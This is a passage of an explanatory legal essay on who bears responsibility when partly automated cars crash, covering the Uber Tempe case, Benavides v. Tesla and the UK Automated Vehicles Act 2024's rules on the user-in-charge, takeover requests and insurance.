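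Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this ranking contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which treats lost vigilance as an inevitable result of so many routine trips. He has a point, since the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and an agency trying to prevent the next crash could reasonably prioritise the causes a company can fix. But watching a television programme is more deliberate than the lapses of attention that Mackworth's participants had while monitoring his clock.

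The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages from those accidents. Even so, news coverage of Vasquez's sentencing repeated the agency's finding that her inattention was the main cause of the crash.

### What happened to each party

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, noted that the settlement avoided a court precedent on who is liable when an automated car crashes.

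The Maricopa County prosecutor had worked with Uber, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She did not explain why. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. With Uber cleared, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest and took the case back.

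In 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). The county attorney, Allister Adel, said that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to control the vehicle safely (Insurance Journal, 2020). Adel thus treated Vasquez like any other driver, although Uber's software was steering.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

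In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore meant that no jury decided whether Vasquez's inattention legally caused Herzberg's death, or how much Uber's decisions should have counted in her favour.

### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect a technology by absorbing the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. Her article opens with the Tempe crash and was written when it was still unclear whether Vasquez would face charges.

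Much of the case fits. Vasquez could not change the software, switch Volvo's emergency braking back on or bring a colleague. Uber controlled all three, had good reason to expect her to be inattentive and had cameras that could have shown it, but only Vasquez was convicted.

One of Elish's main examples shows where the comparison weakens. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were trying to do their job but shut off emergency cooling pumps because their instruments misled them about how much water was in the reactor. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering. She also knew that Uber banned phones.

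Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. That would have been a strong defence if Vasquez had been watching and the car had suddenly swerved. The paper also classes the car as Level 3, which would normally allow the person in the driver's seat to look away until alerted. But the NTSB describes it as a prototype intended for Level 4, and Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road throughout.

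The criminal law therefore treated Vasquez as a "moral crumple zone", because the prosecution left out the people who had made her mistake both likely and dangerous. But the term doesn't fit her own conduct well, since she deserved some of the blame. Uber also faced consequences. It paid a settlement, stopped testing for nine months and closed its Tempe operation.

### How people assign blame

Research suggests that people often blame whoever is on board, even when that person has little control. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station to imagine a crash involving a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not have to operate the steering wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency journey, 21 respondents held the crew primarily responsible, eight chose the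 system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The results for emergency journeys were similar.

These respondents blamed people in their own profession, so they were not simply looking for an outsider to blame. They may have been applying the ordinary rule that an ambulance crew is responsible for its vehicle. The survey was small, covered one station, and asked about operational responsibility rather than legal liability.

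Yamazoe and Yamaguchi summarise earlier studies with more mixed results. In one, people blamed humans less as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. In another, people still assigned some responsibility to occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. In a third, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated car caused a crash than when a human driver did. Jurors might therefore have been willing to consider Uber's role, but no jury heard the case because of the plea.

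### The duties of companies that employ test drivers

Uber itself made the clearest changes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. To do so, it had to change its own radar frequency and work out with Volvo which braking command should take priority, and the two companies solved these problems within nine months. Uber removed the one-second braking delay and changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions.

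Legal duties changed less. Before the crash, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement that they met certain safety and insurance conditions. Companies with a person in the car did not have to submit one, and using a safety driver did not create any duty to make sure that the driver could do the job. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit plans for managing inattentive operators, and that it have experts review the plans before issuing a permit. By late 2019 Arizona had not introduced such a process.

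The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require safety reports from every company testing automated cars and to evaluate them. The reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order helps regulators find problems, but it does not require companies to use a second operator or effectively monitor the first.

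Employers can still be liable in negligence. After Tempe, a company that sent operators out alone and ignored its own camera recordings would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

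## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides fault between driver and manufacturer

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible in August 2025 for a death caused by a Tesla driver, George McGee, while he was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Unlike in the Tempe case, a jury compared the driver's conduct with the company's, but it did so to divide damages rather than to decide criminal guilt.

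### The crash on Card Sound Road

In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts before trial and decided which expert evidence the jury could hear. McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping its automation would help with his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys. On the night of 25 April he was on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, an undivided two-lane rural road with little lighting, where people often walked and parked at the roadside.

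McGee was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combined cruise control with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Tesla limited the cruise control to 45 mph (72 km/h) on this kind of road, but McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Light pressure on the pedal did not switch Autopilot off, so the car kept steering itself. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake, and the car crashed 66 seconds later.

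McGee dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to pick it up, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. The car crossed the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

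McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which is about 11 seconds of driving at 62 mph. This takeover would have been easy for anyone watching the road, unlike many that researchers study in simulators.

### What McGee expected the car to do

McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that he had to stay in control and that Autopilot would not stop at stop signs. But he also thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. A driver can know that braking is his job and still expect the car to brake if he forgets, which makes looking away from the road seem less risky than it is.

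The car's logs contained plenty of evidence that McGee was inattentive. The car gave visual and audible reminders when its steering-wheel sensor did not detect his hands. After three warnings it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. Afterward, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again. The average interruption lasted 2.5 minutes. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash and was one chime away from another.

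### Three alleged design defects

Benavides's estate and Angulo relied mainly on two expert witnesses, the forensic engineer Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, who testified about how drivers respond to automation. They argued that Autopilot had three design defects.

The first was that it worked outside its intended operating conditions. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software also let them use it on Card Sound Road. Moore argued that Tesla could have prevented this in 2019, because the car already had data on its location and the type of road it was on. General Motors had limited its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that SAE International's guidance leaves the driver to decide when to use a Level 2 system, and that its rivals needed stricter limits because their systems allowed hands-free driving.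 Bloom pointed out that Tesla already made some of these decisions for the driver, by blocking Autopilot if the seat belt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off.

The second alleged defect was weak driver monitoring. Some owners fooled the steering-wheel sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. Moore also thought the penalty for ignoring warnings was too mild and that a one-week Autopilot suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of all McGee's later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended on 25 April. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it to the jury. She reasoned that a longer suspension would have either made McGee more careful or, if he carried on as before, made Autopilot much more likely to be unavailable that night.

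A third possibility is that McGee would have avoided suspension by keeping a hand on the wheel while using his phone. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) described him searching for the phone with one hand and holding the wheel with the other. A suspension triggered by the wheel sensor might not have changed that, whereas a camera could have detected that he was looking down. Moore's evidence that suspensions improve behaviour was also thin, since it came from informal conversations with Tesla owners. But Tesla later introduced a one-week suspension, and Bloom doubted that it had done so without expecting some safety benefit.

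The third alleged defect was that the car detected the obstacles and did nothing. Tesla said that it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane and that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash. Its expert tested a Mercedes-Benz, a Subaru and a Volvo. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She allowed night-time tests in which cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph. The plaintiffs objected that the test cars' driver-assistance systems were off, whereas McGee had been using Autopilot.

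The braking theory was the weakest of the three in engineering terms. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently, and Moore could not identify another car that would have stopped. Limiting Autopilot to suitable roads required only a map and a decision to impose the limit, as at least one competitor had already done.

### The failure-to-warn claim

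The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about Autopilot's limits. Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, and Florida law does not require warnings about obvious dangers. Bloom thought the relevant question was instead whether it would be obvious to drivers that they could not rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision.

Tesla's publicity made that less obvious. Tesla claimed in one video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's remarks, but the legal test concerns what a reasonable person would know. Tesla had also commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car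 could drive itself. If the same share of all Tesla owners believes this, that is a lot of people.

The manual did contain clear warnings, including one that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles at speeds over 50 mph. McGee never read the manual. Under Florida law, a customer who did not read a warning usually cannot claim that it was inadequate, because better wording would have made no difference. There is an exception if the manufacturer's own choices kept the customer from reading it. Cummings testified that the electronic manual was hard to use, so Bloom let the jury decide whether the exception applied. The messages on the car's display were easier to see, but Bloom treated them as instructions rather than warnings because they told drivers what to do without mentioning the risk of injury or death.

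A better manual probably would not have prevented this crash. McGee had already ignored enough alerts to cause 23 strikeouts, and he testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the warnings.

Bloom dismissed two other claims. Nobody had shown that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, so there was no manufacturing defect. Benavides and Angulo, as bystanders, had not relied on anything Tesla told its customers, so they could not sue for negligent misrepresentation.

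### Florida's tests and the decision to hold a trial

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Bloom held that the plaintiffs needed to satisfy only the first test.

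The consumer-expectations test covers foreseeable misuse. McGee was using Autopilot on the wrong kind of road and ignoring the instruction to pay attention, but Tesla could still be liable if it should have expected drivers to do this. The logs and the earlier investigations by federal safety agencies were strong evidence that it should have, and the experiments on complacency suggest that such behaviour is common with reliable automation. But manufacturers need not make a product incapable of causing injury, and a Florida statute requires juries to judge a design by the technology available when the product was made.

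The two tests can lead to different results. A buyer who knows that a car can detect a parked vehicle may well expect it to brake, even if no manufacturer has worked out how to make it do so reliably. A claim based on that expectation could satisfy the consumer-expectations test but would probably fail the risk-utility test for lack of an alternative design. The road restriction has a better chance under both tests, although careful drivers would lose steering assistance on country roads.

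Tesla's main argument for avoiding a trial was that McGee alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision, that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent it. Moore also accepted that other drivers ran the same stop sign without Autopilot.

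A judge can decide a claim without a trial only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes, and that the plaintiffs needed to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. McGee's admission proved his own fault but did not rule out Tesla's. If he had been steering, he would probably have paid more attention to the road and might have left the phone on the floor. The jury could reasonably infer this, though nobody could prove it. The link between the design and McGee's behaviour that night is still the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case.

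### How the damages add up

Compensatory damages cover the victims' losses, while punitive damages punish the defendant. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to their law firm, Singleton Schreiber. That makes $129 million in total, which the jury divided by percentage of fault:

- Tesla's share was 33% × $129 million, or about $42.6 million.
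- McGee's share was 67% × $129 million, or about $86.4 million.

McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims on undisclosed terms. Tesla does not have to pay his $86.4 million share, so the victims bear any shortfall between that amount and his settlement.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total damages to about $242.6 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

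Tesla argued after the trial that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensatory damages, and that the US Constitution limits them to an amount equal to that share. It also asked Bloom to cut the total compensation to $69 million, because the jury had awarded more than the plaintiffs asked for. The table shows what Tesla would owe under several possible outcomes.

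| Outcome | Tesla's compensatory share | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Compensation cut to $69m, with equal punitive damages | $22.8m | $22.8m | $45.5m |

The award could differ by more than $70 million depending on which figure is used to calculate the cap. A cap of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, which would not reduce the award. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla also expects a pre-trial agreement to reduce what it pays, even if it loses its appeal.

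### When the injured person is the driver

Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car, and the jury did not reduce their damages for any fault of their own. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes, however, have been the drivers. A driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

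States apply comparative fault differently. Under "pure" comparative fault, an injured driver with losses of $10 million and 67% of the blame can still collect $3.3 million from the manufacturer. Most states use a "modified" version that bars claimants who bear about half the fault or more, so the same driver would get nothing, even if the jury was certain that the car had a design defect. Florida adopted a modified rule in 2023, after the Key Largo crash.

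In a state that bars claimants with more than 50% of the fault, a small change in the jury's percentages can decide whether a driver collects anything. If damages were $10 million, a driver with 49% of the fault would collect $5.1 million, and a driver with 51% would collect nothing. Manufacturers therefore have a particularly strong incentive to show that the driver was mostly to blame, and Level 2 systems make that easier because the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

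### The arguments on appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (*Benavides v. Tesla*, No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla.

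Tesla's central argument is that McGee was extraordinarily reckless. He was speeding in the dark and looking for a phone, and Tesla says no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, as he was. The company argues that manufacturers do not insure the public against reckless drivers, and that any safety feature may embolden a few of them while protecting many other people.

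The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, adds that a company may decide not to offer any new safety features if offering one can make it liable for leaving out others. Restricting Autopilot to certain roads, monitoring drivers with cameras and braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in 2019. The groups also warn that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would brake more often for nonexistent hazards and could be hit from behind.

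When the plaintiffs opposed Tesla's request to avoid a trial, they argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that a driver's mistake excuses the manufacturer only if it is "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". In their view, dropping a phone did not meet that standard. They argued that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention, so McGee's inattention was a predictable result of the defect rather than a separate cause. They claimed only that Tesla could easily have built a much safer car, not that it had to build a perfect one.

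Tesla's claim that no 2019 car would have stopped answers the braking theory but not the other two. The warning about false braking is a serious objection, but also only to the braking theory. Under the road-restriction theory, McGee would have been steering for himself as he approached the junction. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs never identified a car with all the features they wanted, but one missing safeguard could be enough for a design defect. Industry practice is good evidence of what was feasible, and on road restrictions it partly favours the plaintiffs.

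The argument that large awards discourage innovation is harder to dismiss, because if Autosteer prevents more crashes than it causes, roads could become more dangerous when companies stop offering it. But the plaintiffs were asking for safeguards on the feature rather than its removal, and a company could respond to the verdict by adding them.

Tesla has a stronger case on punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence, and in car design cases the manufacturer must have shown a reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, finding that the system was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because that case was at an earlier stage and had less evidence. The evidence in *Benavides* included that the NTSB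 had recommended limiting such systems to suitable roads, that other manufacturers had done so and that Tesla could have done the same. Tesla says the trial undermined the evidence that distinguished the two cases.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That finding alone does not settle whether punitive damages are justified, because a company can commit serious misconduct and still cause less than half of the harm. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award.

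Tesla also says that evidence about Musk's statements, other crashes and its handling of the car's data unfairly turned the jury against it. If the appeals court agrees, it could order a new trial without deciding whether Autopilot was defective.

### Other trials and settlements

Electrek (2026) describes *Benavides* as the first major win for plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot. Tesla had won the first trial over such a death, in a case where the driver had been drinking. Just before another trial, it settled a case about a driver who hit a concrete highway barrier while playing a game on his phone.

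Tesla has continued to settle lawsuits since the verdict. In September 2026 it settled one over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph on a California motorway in 2023 while Autopilot was on. The crash also seriously injured his brother, a passenger. The fire engine was parked across the road to protect the scene of an earlier accident. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that the terms were confidential, and that in June Tesla had settled another case, over a pedestrian's death involving its Full Self-Driving system.

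The judge in the Mendoza case had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, based partly on the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public statements. California uses pure comparative fault, so a jury could have blamed Mendoza for most of the crash and still awarded damages to his family. Both facts gave Tesla a reason to settle, but the settlement is confidential, and outsiders cannot tell from it which fact mattered or whether Tesla would have lost.

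Some crashes give much less reason to blame the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla driver in Texas who pressed the accelerator all the way down and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that pressing the pedal had overridden Autopilot. In *Benavides*, McGee had pressed the pedal by no more than 20%, and his car was still steering itself.

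### How regulators address the same weakness

A verdict comes years after a crash and applies only to the parties in the case. It does not establish exactly how much driver monitoring is enough for other manufacturers. Regulators can set requirements for a whole fleet before more people are hurt, although in the United States they acted slowly on Autopilot.

In 2017, after investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. It sent them to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

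NHTSA later investigated Autopilot itself, and Bloom's order summarises its findings. Many drivers in the crashes it studied braked or steered late, or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers confidence by doing so much of the driving, but had weak controls to keep them attentive. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control, and noted that other companies generally used words such as "assist". UK law now restricts misleading marketing of this kind.

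In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen these controls through a software update. Cummings thought the updated system would probably have suspended McGee's access to Autopilot and so prevented the Key Largo crash. But the recall did not restrict Autosteer to the roads for which Tesla had designed it. NHTSA then opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, and told Tesla that it had identified 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Those crashes show that the update had not eliminated the problem, but one cannot tell whether it reduced the crash rate without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

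UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, makes driver monitoring a condition of approval for Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including EU members. Manufacturers must equip cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, give increasingly urgent warnings, and stop if the driver does not respond. They must also track how their systems perform on the road and report safety problems to the authorities. The United States does not take part in this approval scheme.

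McGee would have found it harder to satisfy a camera-based monitor with one hand on the wheel. The monitor might still have reacted too late on Card Sound Road, because his car travelled about 28 metres every second at 62 mph, and a monitor has to allow brief glances at the mirrors and dashboard. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have protected people at that junction without depending on how quickly a camera detected that McGee had looked down.

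## The UK Automated Vehicles Act: responsibility passes from driver to company

In Tempe and Key Largo, the person in the driver's seat was legally the driver even though software was steering. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes that in Great Britain for cars the government has authorised as self-driving. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the seat generally commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light, and a company has to answer to the regulator instead.

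The Act follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. It became law in May 2024, but nobody can rely on its central rules yet because the government cannot authorise a car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Ministers plan to submit that statement in 2027.

### The self-driving test

A car passes the self-driving test if it has a feature meant to let it travel "autonomously" and can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A system that needs a driver to keep watch therefore fails, however well it drives. Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 and Uber's test car would both have failed.

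The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a car is self-driving, whereas SAE International leaves the choice of automation level to the manufacturer. The minister has a good deal of discretion, because the Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

The minister authorises each feature separately, for particular places and circumstances. A car could therefore count as self-driving only on motorways in daylight. The authorisation must also specify how a person switches the feature on and off, so that investigators can establish whether it was driving at a given moment.

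### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The company must be competent, financially sound and of good repute, and it is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. A public register will name the company behind each authorisation.

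If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, it commits a "traffic infraction". The regulator can then order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The regulator does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless. The minister can also suspend the authorisation, even after a single infraction, and people would then have to drive the car themselves.

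The company does not take over the driver's criminal liability, however, and its own offences mainly concern information. It commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The employee it nominated as responsible for that information also commits the offence and can face up to five years in prison, but has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. Someone who deliberately destroys safety records can face 14 years in prison if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured somebody.

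The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) justify these offences by citing gaps the Law Commissions found in existing law, including the law on corporate manslaughter. Proving that a company withheld a test result is much easier than convicting it over a death that resulted from many people's decisions. But a company that honestly reports a poor design will face only regulatory penalties for the driving itself, and the government has yet to set the maximum amount. If that maximum is low, a large manufacturer may accept the penalties as a routine expense.

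### The user-in-charge

The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving. This person must be in the car and in a position to control it, but not controlling it. According to the Department for Transport, they must also have a driving licence, be fit to drive and stay awake. They must not use a mobile phone, but they do not have to watch the road.

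Under section 47, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the car drives. Without this immunity, the user-in-charge could be guilty through no fault of their own, because many traffic offences, such as speeding, require no proof of carelessness or intent.

The user-in-charge keeps the driver's other duties. They must make sure the car is insured and roadworthy, any load is secure and children wear seat belts. They also commit a new offence if they switch on the feature when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car is in a dangerous state. If this causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

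Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The user-in-charge has not taken over by the end of the period allowed by a takeover request.
- They voluntarily leave the car where it is illegally parked or stopped.
- The car uses a road without someone paying a required toll or charge.
- The feature is driving outside its authorised conditions because the user-in-charge deliberately interfered with the equipment, or knew that someone else had.

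The last exception is narrow. If a car lets its user switch on a motorway feature on a country road, and nobody has tampered with it, the user keeps the immunity and the company faces the penalties. The rule covers offences rather than damages, but it gives companies a reason to build in a road restriction like the one Tesla left out of the car in *Benavides*.

### A ten-second takeover

The Act requires a takeover request, which it calls a "transition demand", to give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare to take control and then do so, but it does not set a specific length. Ten seconds is a realistic assumption, since UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane-keeping, requires the car to wait at least that long for the driver to respond before starting an emergency stop. At 70 mph (113 km/h), the British motorway limit, a car travels 313 metres in ten seconds.

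Suppose a car drives itself along a motorway at 80 mph and then issues a takeover request.

| Time of the offence | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds before the request | The car is speeding | The company |
| 6 seconds after the request | The person has not taken over, and the car is still speeding | The company |
| 13 seconds after the request | The person has not taken over, and the car stops illegally in a motorway lane | The person, unless the car breached its requirements for handling an unanswered request. The regulator may also act against the company |
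| 9 seconds after the request | The person took over at 8 seconds and is still slowing down | The company for the speeding before the takeover. The person only if a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down |

The car must keep driving safely and legally for the full ten seconds and give another signal at the end. It must also deal safely with a person who never responds. If it fails to do so, for example by swerving into a barrier, the person keeps their immunity for any resulting offence.

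The law treats someone who loses the immunity as the driver, but it does not attribute everything the car did to them, so they are not automatically guilty. Someone who collapsed after two seconds could still use the ordinary defence that sudden illness had left them unable to act.

The protection after a takeover may be very short. A person who takes control at eight seconds has immunity for an offence that results from what the car did earlier, provided they drive to the standard of a careful and competent driver. But section 48 removes the immunity for acts "after" the period has ended. On a literal reading, a person who takes over at 9.5 seconds has only half a second of protection, even if the car has left them in a situation that takes three seconds to correct. No court has yet had to decide whether Parliament intended this.

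### Who has to prove what

Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime. Under section 51, however, someone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not run out. English courts usually require a defendant to prove such facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the facts are more likely true than not. If the person instead argues that the car mishandled an unanswered request to take over, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

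Most of the relevant evidence will be in the car's logs, which the company may control. The company may also have a reason to argue that the person was driving, because it could face a penalty if the car was driving itself. Regulations can require companies to share data, and the Act specifically mentions sharing it with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but not with the defendant. The government should give defendants a clear right to this data, because the immunity does little to protect someone who cannot prove that the feature was on.

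### Does the takeover duty bring back the attention problem?

The Act lets people look away from the road and then makes them responsible at a fixed moment, whether or not they understand what is happening around them. The natural objection is that a person who has not watched the road for an hour is badly prepared to start driving at ten seconds' notice. In the takeover experiments, reading or holding a device slowed drivers further.

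The Act's defenders can reply that responding to an alarm is much easier than noticing a failure unprompted. The user-in-charge does not have to detect anything the car has missed. If the car fails to recognise a stationary lorry and never issues a request to take over, the company is responsible for the result. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart concluded in their report that the person need not monitor the car. They also called for a clear signal that uses more than one sense, and for enough time to regain awareness of the situation. If the person still does not respond, the car must handle the situation without them.

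This addresses the problem of vigilance well, because the law no longer relies on someone noticing a rare and silent failure, but it addresses the problem of resuming control less well. Suppose 100,000 drivers each receive two requests a week to resume control, and 2% of requests go unanswered after ten seconds. That would leave about 208,000 unanswered requests a year. Safety would then depend on what the cars did next, and stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous even when the car does it correctly.

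Ending the immunity also creates a bad incentive. A confused person may be safer letting the car stop by itself, but they lose their immunity for the stop unless they take the wheel before the time runs out. A longer period would reduce this pressure, and the government should base it on the slowest drivers who can legally use the car. The rules for this period are still missing. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence, covered takeover requests, and the draft safety principles leave the handover to other regulations.

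### Who pays the victim

Part 1 of the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, set out in the official text *Automated vehicles* (2022), governs compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured people. Claimants do not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer is liable even if the car only partly caused the accident.

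Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, causing them £1 million in losses, and a court finds the pedestrian 20% to blame for stepping out without looking. The insurer pays £800,000. It can then recover money from anyone else who would have been liable to the pedestrian, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car. If the insurer cannot prove a defect, it bears the cost and will probably pass it on through premiums.

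The plaintiffs in *Benavides* waited more than six years for a verdict on whether Autopilot was defective. The 2018 Act would prevent a similar wait when a self-driving car injures someone. It would not have covered the *Benavides* crash, because it applies only to cars that do not need anyone to monitor them.

The person in the driver's seat can also claim, but the insurer can refuse to pay the person in charge if the accident happened entirely because they negligently let the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. The policy can also exclude injuries to an insured person who made prohibited software changes or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

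The moment of takeover therefore affects compensation as well as criminal liability. A person injured while the car is driving itself can claim under the 2018 Act. If they take over and crash through their own carelessness, they may have no claim for their injuries, because compulsory motor insurance covers harm to other people. Victims outside the car should be compensated in both cases.

### Cars with nobody ready to drive

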